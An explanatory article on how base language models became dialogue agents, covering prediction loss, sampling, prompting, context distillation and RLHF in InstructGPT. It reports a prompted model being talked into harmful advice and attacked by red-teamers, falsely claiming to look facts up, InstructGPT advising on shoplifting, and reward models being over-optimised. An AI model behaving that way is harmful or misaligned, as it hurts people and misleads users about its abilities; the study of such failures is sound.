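# Why the step from next-word prediction to a dialogue agent looked like a jump, and whether it can be explained

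## What a next-word predictor does and what a dialogue agent does

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. The idea goes back to the late 1940s, when the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a hidden passage letter by letter to estimate how much information English carries. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) recounts that Fred Jelinek's group at IBM built such models for speech recognition between 1975 and 1985 and coined the term "language model". For decades, language models ran inside other software, where users didn't see them. GPT-3, a large model OpenAI released in 2020, had still learned only to predict text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answers questions and carries out instructions.

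A base model is a language model trained only to predict existing text. A dialogue agent takes turns with a user and tries to do what the user asks. Many observers saw a leap between the two, and some saw something like a miracle. The machine-learning researcher John Langford rejected that way of thinking in *An AI Miracle Malcontent* (2023) because it leaves no structure for reasoning about the future.

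### Prediction, loss and sampling

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with the space attached. Tokenizers split words in other languages into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values are all positive and add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example for the text "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

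Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of running the model over real text and penalising it according to how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a stretch of T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over all T positions, of log p(true token, given all the true tokens before it)

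Suppose the true continuation of the example is "all the fish". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, then "the" 0.77 after "all", and "fish", say, 0.50 after "all the". The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.82, 0.26 and 0.69, and their average is 0.59. If the model had given "fish" only 0.01, the third figure would have been 4.61 and the average 1.90. A token's negative logarithm is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it becomes large as that probability approaches 0.

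After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates which small change to each adjustable number in the model would lower the loss, and makes those changes. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion such numbers. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the word that actually comes next. The model also picks up a good deal of knowledge as it learns to predict. For example, it cannot reliably give a high probability to the words after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" unless its numbers somehow encode who wrote the book. But the loss does not measure whether the text helps anybody.

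To write text, a program runs the model, picks one token using the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. Stephen Wolfram, in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), found that essays written by always picking the likeliest token are flat and sometimes repeat themselves word for word. Picking tokens strictly in proportion to their probabilities produces strange sentences, because there are so many unlikely tokens that the program picks one of them often enough to cause problems. The usual compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Wolfram settled on 0.8 for essays and acknowledged that he had no theoretical basis for the choice.

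### The frog in ancient Greece

This procedure can produce odd results when a person types in a request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave two models a one-sentence request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. The models were GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training on examples and judgements from people.

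GPT-3 replied, in good French, with three more requests for stories. One was about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their tales, one about a young man's adventure in a distant age, and one about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. InstructGPT wrote the story. In it, a lost and exhausted frog hears that a time machine is one of the best ways to travel, jumps in, and is soon hurrying through the sloping streets of the ancient city. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt because it shows the contrast well, but they did not hand-pick the outputs.

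It is tempting to say that GPT-3 misunderstood. As a prediction, though, its reply is sensible. A sentence asking for a story about a time-travelling frog, standing alone with no name or greeting around it, is the kind of thing that turns up in a list of writing exercises, and in such a list the next line is another exercise. GPT-3's requests even keep to the theme, as a teacher's list might. The same sentence could also stand at the head of a pupil's finished story or in a forum post, and the model's probabilities amount to a blend of these cases:

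p(continuation) = the sum, over kinds of document, of p(kind, given the text so far) × p(continuation, given that kind)

If seven in ten of the pages containing such a sentence were lists of exercises (an invented figure), a well-trained predictor would continue with exercises about seven times in ten. It would also sometimes continue with the story, but less often. Jurafsky and Martin give a simpler example from early work with GPT models, in which a request to translate "The small dog" into French produced the English sentence "The small dog crossed the road."

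Ouyang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and a model can become very good at the first without getting any better at the second.

### How a predictor can hold a conversation

The predicted next word depends on the surrounding document, so one way to get an answer is to change the document. Jurafsky and Martin put "Q:" before the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* and "A:" after it. The web has many question-and-answer lists in this form, so "Charles" becomes a likely next token, followed by "Darwin".

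A next-word predictor needs only a simple program outside the model to hold a conversation. The program starts a text with a line or two explaining that a person is talking with a knowledgeable assistant. It then adds a label for the person, the user's message, and a label for the assistant, and has the model continue the text. Because the transcript stops after the assistant's label, the likely continuation is something an assistant would say.

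Left alone, the model would continue past the end of the reply and write the person's next line, then the answer to that, because transcripts go on that way. So the program checks the output for a stop sequence, typically the label that opens the person's turn. When it finds one, it cuts the text off there, shows the reply to the user and waits. It then appends the user's actual message, adds the assistant's label again, and calls the model on the entire transcript. In this simple arrangement the model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever it seems to remember of the conversation is in the transcript.

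Current systems work in much the same way, with tidier labels. OpenAI documents the format for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. Reserved tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and every message carries a role, such as user or assistant. One special token means the reply is complete and the surrounding program should stop generating. For the next turn, the program feeds back the earlier messages with the new one added, generally leaving out the model's earlier working notes. When the model calls a tool, such as a weather service, the program inserts the result as another message, where the user's words would otherwise go. Unlike a base model, the gpt-oss models were trained on this format, and OpenAI warns that they will not work correctly without it.

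### The stages of training

Developers turn a base model into a dialogue agent through further training, called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies to requests. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it is computed only on the tokens of the reply. Next, people, or sometimes other models, compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on people's choices so that it can score replies nobody has judged, and then train the language model to write replies that score highly. More recently, developers have also rewarded correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. After post-training, the model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities,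 but the probabilities are different.

### Four things that might have jumped

A discontinuity here means a change much larger than the earlier trend in the same measure would predict. The choice of measure matters because people who say that AI jumped in 2022 or 2023 can mean quite different things.

When people describe what a model can do, they may mean its measured ability, which is how well it does when a competent person sets up the task, with careful wording and perhaps a few worked examples in the prompt (the text placed before the point where the model starts to write). Or they may mean its default behaviour, which is how it responds when somebody types the bare request. The two can differ widely, as they did in GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that when GPT-3 was given a short program and a question about one of its variables, it answered about half the time. In the sample they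 print, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead. They also note that GPT-3 could handle such tasks, and requests in other languages, with more careful prompting. Ability and default behaviour can also move in opposite directions. The training that made people strongly prefer InstructGPT's replies also lowered its scores on some standard tests.

Pretraining loss doesn't capture much of what a model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss by OpenAI's own figures, though they are almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

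A system's usefulness to an untrained person depends heavily on its default behaviour, but also on things unrelated to the model's internals, such as whether there is a web page with a text box and whether the service costs money. Someone who had spent 2021 learning to write prompts for GPT-3 probably gained much less from ChatGPT than someone who had never heard of a prompt.

Public awareness can rise sharply on the day a company opens a free website, even if no model has changed. A person who first encountered the technology that week would see years of gradual improvement all at once. Their surprise would be real, but they would wrongly attribute it to a sudden advance in the technology.

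### What would count as an explanation

Descriptions of how engineers build these systems are easy to find. *Understanding the Ingredients in ChatGPT is Simpler Than You Think* (2023), an introduction from Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, gives the recipe in a few lines but acknowledges that why and when the result works well is a really complex problem. A structural explanation must also break the change into parts whose separate effects people can test and use for prediction. Three tests can distinguish such an explanation from a recipe.

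One way to test whether an ingredient matters is to remove it and see if the result changes. The frog example does this by comparing GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which share an architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning on human data. A removal test shows what an ingredient does in that set-up, but it cannot rule out a substitute, and a well-chosen transcript prompt is an obvious candidate.

The next test is to measure how much the ingredient contributes, and to which of the four things above. This is complicated because the contributions of a dialogue agent's ingredients do not simply add up. For example, a model with neither pretraining nor fine-tuning might satisfy 0 per cent of requests, one with fine-tuning alone also 0, one with pretraining alone 30, and one with both 90. Fine-tuning would then add 60 points to a pretrained model and nothing to an untrained one, while pretraining would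 add 30 points without fine-tuning and 90 with it. Fine-tuning accounts for two thirds of the result only if pretraining is counted first, so a measured contribution is meaningful only if the other ingredients present are also stated.

Prediction is the hardest of the three. Someone with an explanation should be able to say beforehand what will happen in a new case, such as a larger model or less feedback, and the prediction should be one that could turn out wrong. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) shows that success at this can be partial. It reports that pretraining loss on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. But the post says it was "not at all clear a priori" that fluent conversation or productive step-by-step reasoning would appear at those particular values. It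 expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7 but cannot say which, so almost any impressive new ability would seem to confirm the forecast.

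## 2019 to 2021: dialogue from a prompt alone

People held conversations with base models well before ChatGPT. They wrote a suitable opening and let the model continue it, with no training beyond pretraining. Whatever base models could already do with a prompt in 2021 can't be credited to later methods.

### Doing a task from the text in front of it

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gave an early sign that a prompt alone could produce dialogue. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) gave the model a passage followed by questions about it, and took what it wrote next as the answers. On CoQA, a test of this kind, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. It matched or beat three of the four systems it was compared with, without using any of CoQA's more than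 127,000 training examples.

GPT-2 was hard to steer, though. In *GPT-3 Creative Writing*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2020) recalls that when prompted with poetry, the model would write a few lines of verse, then end the text and start a news article about Donald Trump. Branwen had to fine-tune it on poems to get poems reliably.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with over a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-2. A user could show it a few tweets, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", then an unlabeled tweet, and GPT-3 would usually supply a label. It could also translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic from examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, although none of the model's parameters change. The examples are part of the text that the model is continuing, and they have no effect on its next conversation.

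Branwen had to read 50 to 100 poems from GPT-2, fine-tuned on poetry, to find one worth keeping, but only three to five from GPT-3 with a good prompt and no fine-tuning. These figures are rough and reflect one reader's taste, but the gap is large. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen adds that nobody would have expected such writing from GPT-3's scores on the standard language tests.

### An assistant in the first line

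OpenAI let people on a waiting list try GPT-3 through a web page called the Playground, which came with ready-made prompts. The chat prompt began with a description of a conversation with an AI assistant that was "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". Next, a human asks the AI who it is, and the AI replies that OpenAI created it and offers to help. The user then added their own first message. Ouyang and colleagues include this opening among their invented but realistic examples of what customers sent to GPT-3, with a user who says they are feeling down.

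The helpful assistant was one of many characters a prompt could set up. Another of these examples introduces Steven, who likes Netflix and hasn't left his home in two weeks, and has GPT-3 write his side of a chat with a friend. In *GPT-3* (2020), an early user's account, Merzmensch describes changing the assistant in the chat prompt from helpful and very friendly to "brutal, stupid and very unfriendly". This changed the whole dialogue, and Merzmensch compares the result to Marvin the Paranoid Android, the gloomy robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

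Users could also shape the assistant's behavior with examples. One question-and-answer prompt in the list from Ouyang and colleagues includes a question about Batman, answered with an explanation of who he is, and a question about "torsalplexity", a made-up word, answered with just a question mark. With a couple of examples like that, GPT-3 becomes more likely to write a question mark than to invent a definition.

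### Why a prompt works

The text that a base model learns from has a great many writers, including experts, bores, novelists and people who write insults under videos. The model's probabilities blend the possible kinds of document, as in the frog example, and they average over the possible writers in the same way. Each writer's weight follows from Bayes' rule:

p(writer, given the prompt) = p(writer) × p(prompt, given the writer) ÷ the sum of the same product over all writers

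Suppose that, before any prompt, a helpful expert accounts for 1 per cent of the average and everyone else for 99 per cent, so the odds on the expert are 1 to 99. The prompt contains five example turns, and the expert is three times as likely as the others to write each one. Together, the five turns multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243. The odds become 243 to 99, which raises the expert's share to 243 ÷ (243 + 99), or about 71 per cent. The share would be 3 per cent after one turn, 21 per cent after three and 99.8 per cent after ten. A line describing the assistant shifts the shares in the same way, because it is also more likely to appear above some conversations than others.

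These figures are invented, and the calculation is simplified. In reality, the factor of three would shrink as the prompt went on, because the writers who were still plausible would be the ones who most resemble the expert. GPT-3 also contains no list of writers. The formula describes an ideal predictor, and Branwen suggests that training on enough varied text pushes a large network towards behaving like one.

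The way prompts fail supports this picture. When Branwen asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 would begin one and then drift into one-line reviews of famous novels, which often appear near such titles. Writing the first two or three sentences of a parody into the prompt fixed the problem. Branwen also cites Reynolds and McDonell, who found in 2021 that the GPT-3 researchers' prompt for translating French, which had ten worked examples, did worse than a prompt with no examples that labelled one line "French" and the next "English". Apparently the layout of the ten examples made them look like a story to be continued. If the examples had been teaching GPT-3 to translate, ten should have worked better than none. GPT-3 could already translate, and the prompt had to make clear that a translation came next.

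Example turns cannot always single out the expert. Suppose the other 99 per cent includes a bluffer, at 1 per cent, who writes exactly as the expert does but makes up whatever they don't know. The bluffer is just as likely to write the five example turns, so the weights become 243 for the expert, 243 for the bluffer and 98 for everyone else. The expert's share is then only 42 per cent, and more such turns can never raise it above half.

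### Fourteen invented conversations

In December 2021 two laboratories reported careful trials of the method. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a prompt could make a model helpful, honest and harmless (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). For the prompt, two of them wrote 14 conversations, about 4,600 words, between a person and an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. They wrote these without much design and before the tests existed, so they could not have fitted the prompt to them. The team tried the prompt on a family of models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

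For the main test, the team wrote about 200 items, each with a request, a better reply and a worse one. They counted a model as choosing the reply with the higher value of

log [p(reply, given the request) ÷ p(reply)]

This measures how much the request raises the probability of the reply. Raw probability would favour short replies, since every extra token lowers it.

Larger models chose better even without the prompt. The prompt raised scores significantly, and the gain grew with model size. None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet with the prompt, larger models also did better on the harmlessness items and often avoided harmful behaviour in open conversation. The mixture of writers could explain this. Someone who stays polite and careful through 14 conversations is more likely than most people to refuse to help hurt somebody,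 so raising that writer's share also makes refusals more likely. Askell and colleagues found the result mildly encouraging but not surprising, because larger models are generally better at picking up what a prompt implies. However, they had written the test items themselves and had not tried to separate good conduct from ability.

They also ran an automatic toxicity detector on the models' continuations of 1,000 sentence openings. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall with size when the prompt was included. The prompted runs also contained a direct request for a non-toxic ending to the sentence and a promise from the assistant to provide one, which weakens the comparison because those two lines may explain much of the difference.

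The prompt made small models worse at some tasks. On two tests of writing short Python functions, it significantly lowered the smaller models' scores, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it. On a third test, predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confuses small models. Its 4,600 words only distract a model that can't infer from them what kind of writer is at work.

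Contractors also made about 6,000 comparisons between pairs of replies, each time picking the more helpful and honest one. With the same full prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model beat the 200-million one 84 per cent of the time but beat the 13-billion one only 55 per cent of the time. The team blamed the narrow second margin on hurried raters with little training. On the largest model, a prompt with one conversation instead of 14 won 47 per cent of comparisons against the full prompt, so the other 13 conversations added little that these raters noticed. The team expected models with no prompt to break the dialogue format and left them out, so it didn't measure how much the first conversation added.

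### Moving the prompt into the model

A long prompt is expensive. These models could read 8,192 tokens at a time, and the 14 conversations left room for only about 1,500. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt and X is other text. The original model, p₀, receives the prompt and does not change, while the model in training, p_θ, never receives the prompt. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities from p_θ are from those from p₀. It is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of p₀ × log (p₀ ÷ p_θ).

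Suppose that, for a single token after some request, the prompted model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Write" 0.1, while the unprompted model reverses these probabilities. Both models distribute the remaining 0.3 identically among other tokens. The divergence is 0.6 × log 6 + 0.1 × log (1/6), or about 0.90. It falls to zero when the unprompted model's probabilities match the prompted model's.

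The team put the prompt before a large body of text, half of it ordinary pretraining data and half questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. At each position, they recorded the 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities, and grouped all other tokens into a 51st category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities.

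Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations would be simpler than context distillation, but it would make text of that kind more likely. A prompt makes the model continue from a particular point, and context distillation preserves that effect. The team illustrated the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list gives very high probabilities to numbers in counting order, but not to 64 as the start of a new text.

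The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, though contractors slightly preferred the prompted ones. The assistant had become the model's default behaviour, and the 14 conversations were the only dialogue anyone had written for the purpose.

### Gopher in conversation

The other trial, at DeepMind, used a larger model, Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), who introduced Gopher in *Scaling Language Models*, first prompted it three times with only the question "What am I thinking?" One continuation was about lying awake in bed at 12:37 am, one was about films to see after the Golden Globes, and one was a string of further questions.

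They then wrote a prompt of roughly 800 tokens. It describes Gopher as a highly knowledgeable assistant that is respectful, polite and inclusive and always tells the truth, and then gives a scripted sample conversation. In it, Gopher declines to compare American presidents, asks a user who types random letters to rephrase, and advises a user with a tingling leg to see a doctor. When asked how clever it is, Gopher replies that it is a genius and can do pretty much anything that is safe and inclusive.

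With this prompt, Gopher could hold a conversation. In one transcript it discusses cell biology, names two dangerous strains of *E. coli* and gives a correct link to a Wikipedia article, but it also wrongly says that all single-celled organisms are prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus). Other transcripts are worse. In one, Gopher names the wrong winner of the 2021 US Open, leaves out French Guiana when asked about French speakers in South America, gives e^(iπ) + 1 as 2 instead of 0, and then denies any uncertainty about its answers. In another, it explains what the Schwarzschild metric describes and, a few questions later, gives 15 × 7 as 5.

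Rae and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations and did not count errors, saying only that successes and failures were both common. They did measure toxicity, which increased with model size without the dialogue prompt but not with it. Askell and colleagues had found much the same with different models and a different detector, so the effect is probably real, however much the wording of the requests affected the Anthropic results.

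The DeepMind team also tested whether training on dialogue would improve on prompting alone. They searched their web data for text in which two speakers take strict turns, as in a printed interview, and fine-tuned Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of it. Raters then compared its replies with the original model's, with both models given the same dialogue prompt. Over 1,400 ratings, they preferred the fine-tuned model 50 per cent of the time, give or take 4 points, which surprised the team. That margin rules out a large advantage but not a small one. The result makes sense if the model had already learned from pretraining how conversations go. More interviews would then teach it little, and interviews don't show what people want from an assistant.

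### What prompting left undone

The prompted models were unreliable. When a user asked Gopher how to make someone's life hell, it called this a horrible question in one transcript and suggested that the user get help. In another, it objected that this sounded unkind, but after the user said it was OK just this once, it suggested making the victim sick and telling them they were going to die. A prompt sets the odds at the start of a conversation, but everything written afterwards counts as evidence too. In the invented example above, a single later turn that was three times *less* likely to come from the helpful expert would cut the expert's share from 71 per cent to 45. Rae and colleagues describe an attack in which other researchers used Gopher to write provocative questions for its prompted version. The replies included insults and discriminatory jokes, and some mentioned the rule against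 such talk before breaking it.

Honesty about the system's own abilities was a harder problem. When a user asked about the history of Prague Castle, Gopher offered to look it up, and after the user agreed it replied with dates and the names of kings. It had no means of looking anything up. People who make such an offer in writing usually can look things up, so the exchange is a good prediction of what a knowledgeable person would write. The training text contains no writer with Gopher's mixture of abilities, and a prompt can only make the model more likely to imitate some of the writers who are there. Askell and colleagues similarly feared that prompting would produce an imitation of an honest expert, which might, for instance, imply that it could book a flight. Their own coding test shows how easily this happens. In the lead-in they wrote for the assistant, it says it has tested the function,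 although the model has not yet written any of the code.

Prompting also took a lot of work. Twilio's *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020) shows programmers how to build a bot that explains things to a five-year-old. The user has to invent a label for each kind of line, write a sample explanation, enter one of the labels as a stop sequence, and choose a temperature. A stray space at the end of the prompt could spoil the output. Branwen advised people to rethink the prompt if a question about a horse's eyes produced a knock-knock joke, and argued that a failure shows nothing about GPT-3's abilities until somebody has tried other prompts. That is a fair rule for measuring ability, but it didn't much help users who only wanted an answer.

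Branwen doubted that GPT-3 needed fine-tuning for poetry. But for the many tasks on which a plain prompt did badly, Branwen expected fine-tuning on all of them together to work at least as well as finding the right prompt for each, with much less human effort.

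## 2022: a small amount of human feedback changes the default behaviour

OpenAI did roughly what Branwen had suggested when it trained InstructGPT on thousands of different requests at once. The extra training, which Ouyang and colleagues described in March 2022, took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. The main technique, RLHF, was already five years old and came from work on video games and simulated robots.

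### From backflips to summaries

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to get more of it. Someone has to define the reward, but it isn't clear how to write a formula for a good backflip, even though most people can tell a good one from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead learned the reward from people's choices. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward for a second network, which controlled the robot. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach the backflip.

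Two years later, a team at OpenAI tried the method on language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People read an excerpt from a book and picked the most cheerful of four continuations or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. After the model was tuned on 5,000 such choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. Collecting 20,000 choices brought no further gain.

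Summaries went less well, because the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which wasn't what the researchers wanted. After 60,000 judgements, raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96 per cent of cases for posts on the discussion site Reddit and 84 per cent for news articles, but taking the first three sentences of the text did better still. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a rater in a hurry can check for them quickly, so raters rewarded copying.

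In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked much more closely with their raters, who ended up agreeing with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team used models built like GPT-3. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on human feedback to those written by Reddit users 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the advantage came from the tuned models writing longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters.

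The team also found that a little training against the reward model improved the summaries, but people liked them less after much more training. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. The reward model had been trained on a narrow range of summaries, and heavy training against it produced text unlike any of them.

### Forty contractors

By 2020, researchers had already applied RLHF to pretrained language models, one task at a time. InstructGPT extended it to whatever customers might ask. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, which included spotting sensitive content and ranking replies much as the researchers did.

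Customers didn't often send GPT-3 plain instructions, so the contractors wrote the first training requests themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on example replies and let customers try it in the Playground. Their prompts supplied most of the later data. Requests to write something, such as a story or an advertisement, were the largest category of these prompts at 46 per cent, while chat made up only 8 per cent.

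The training had three stages:

1. For about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by contractors, a contractor also wrote a reply, and GPT-3 learned to imitate it. The replies were short. For the contractors' own prompts, half were 18 tokens or fewer.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from the models. Nine ranked replies contain 36 pairs, so one prompt could provide many comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
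3. For about 31,000 customer prompts, nobody wrote or ranked anything. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted the language model so that its replies earned higher scores from the reward model.

### How the reward model learns

The reward model's loss is

loss(θ) = −E[ (1 ÷ number of pairs) × the sum, over pairs, of log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, and y_w and y_l are two replies to it, of which the contractor ranked y_w higher. The score that the reward model, with parameters θ, gives to reply y is r_θ(x, y). E means the average over all prompts. K ranked replies make K(K − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, and dividing by this number stops a prompt with nine replies from counting for more than a prompt with four. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

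Suppose two replies score 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a contractor would choose the first. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose the first reply and 1.31 if they chose the second. Christiano and colleagues, who used the same idea, compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

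The reward model correctly predicted 72 per cent of the choices made by contractors whose rankings it had trained on, and 70 per cent of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so there was little room to do better.

### What the language model maximises

In the third stage, training adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

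objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β × log( π_φ(y | x) ÷ π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ × E[ log π_φ(z) ]

The language model being trained has parameters φ and assigns probability π_φ(y | x) to reply y after prompt x. The fixed reference model is the same model after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, and it assigns probability π_SFT(y | x) to the same reply. The first average is over customer prompts and the replies that the model being trained writes to them. The second is over pieces of ordinary pretraining text, z. The numbers β and γ set the weights of the two added terms, and OpenAI used 0.02 and 27.8.

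The term with β penalizes moving away from the starting model. Its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure also used in context distillation, so researchers call it the KL penalty. It keeps the replies close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

For example, suppose training doubles the probability of every token in a 50-token reply. The ratio is then 2^50, its logarithm is about 34.7, and the penalty is 0.02 × 34.7, or 0.69. When two replies' scores differ by 0.69, the odds are two to one that a contractor would choose the higher-scoring reply. So the change is worth making only if this reply would beat the model's usual ones about two times in three.

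Without the γ term, the best possible model has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues give:

π_best(y | x) is proportional to π_SFT(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) ÷ β)

As in the calculation for the prompt and its imagined writers, each reply starts with some probability, which is then multiplied by a factor, so a reply that starts at zero stays there. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore a reweighting of replies that the model could already have written. But the reweighting can be drastic. With β at 0.02, a reply that scores 0.1 higher than another has its relative odds multiplied by e^5, or about 148, though real training stops well short of this ideal.

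The last term, with γ, is next-token prediction again. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on several standard tests. Making the KL penalty 100 times stronger didn't restore the scores, but mixing in pretraining text mostly did. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5 out of 100 and InstructGPT only 15.2. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 35.3 and 33.3, so InstructGPT had kept most of the ability.

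### Four rungs

Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of the 175-billion-parameter model. To give GPT-3 a fair chance, two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a request, and the team used the text that the reward model scored highest. Raters liked InstructGPT most, followed by the model after supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 with the added text, and plain GPT-3.

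| Model | What it adds to GPT-3 | Raters preferred InstructGPT to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Nothing | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a good prompt | An opening that took an hour to find | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 example replies | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Example replies, rankings and reinforcement learning | – |

The reward model's formula for relating scores to preferences gives a rough estimate of how far apart the models are. InstructGPT's 85 per cent win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a score difference of log(85 ÷ 15), or 1.73, and its 71 per cent win rate against GPT-3 with a good prompt corresponds to 0.90. By this estimate, a good prompt covers almost half the distance from GPT-3 to InstructGPT without any further training. The same calculation puts the supervised model about 40 per cent of the way, below the prompted one, although raters preferred the supervised model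 when they compared the two directly. The preferences don't fit neatly on a single scale, so the figures support nothing more precise than "about half" for either model.

The step from supervised fine-tuning to InstructGPT also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's training also used the rankings for 33,000 prompts, and nobody tested how well the model would have done if the contractors had spent the same hours writing more example replies. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that their study of summaries lacked the same comparison, though they had reason to expect imitation to fall short because its loss penalises an invented fact in much the same way as a poor choice of synonym.

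The evidence for an overall preference for InstructGPT is stronger. The test prompts came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data also ranked the models similarly.

One of the printed samples asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 continues the recipe with an instruction to bake uncovered at 350° for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT also begins with a baking instruction but then writes the list. It includes eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef, although the recipe gives neither quantity. In tasks where the answer should come only from a text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

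The new default was to do what the user asked, even if the request was harmful. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 wrote more questions of the same sort, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical advice. During training, the contractors had prioritized helpfulness to the user over truth and harmlessness, and OpenAI left refusals for later work.

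### Under 2 per cent of the computing

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, or about 0.1 per cent as much, and the reinforcement learning run took 60, or about 1.6 per cent. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* reports about 20,000 hours of human feedback, roughly equal to ten people working full time for a year.

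These figures are a good reason to put more resources into tuning, as Ouyang and colleagues argue. Tuning needed so little because it started from a model that could already write French and explain code, so its 2 per cent share of the compute doesn't measure how much it contributed to the result.

### A hundred times smaller

In the best-known result, raters preferred replies from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3, with 175 billion. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early commentary, described this as "equal performance" with about 100 times fewer parameters.

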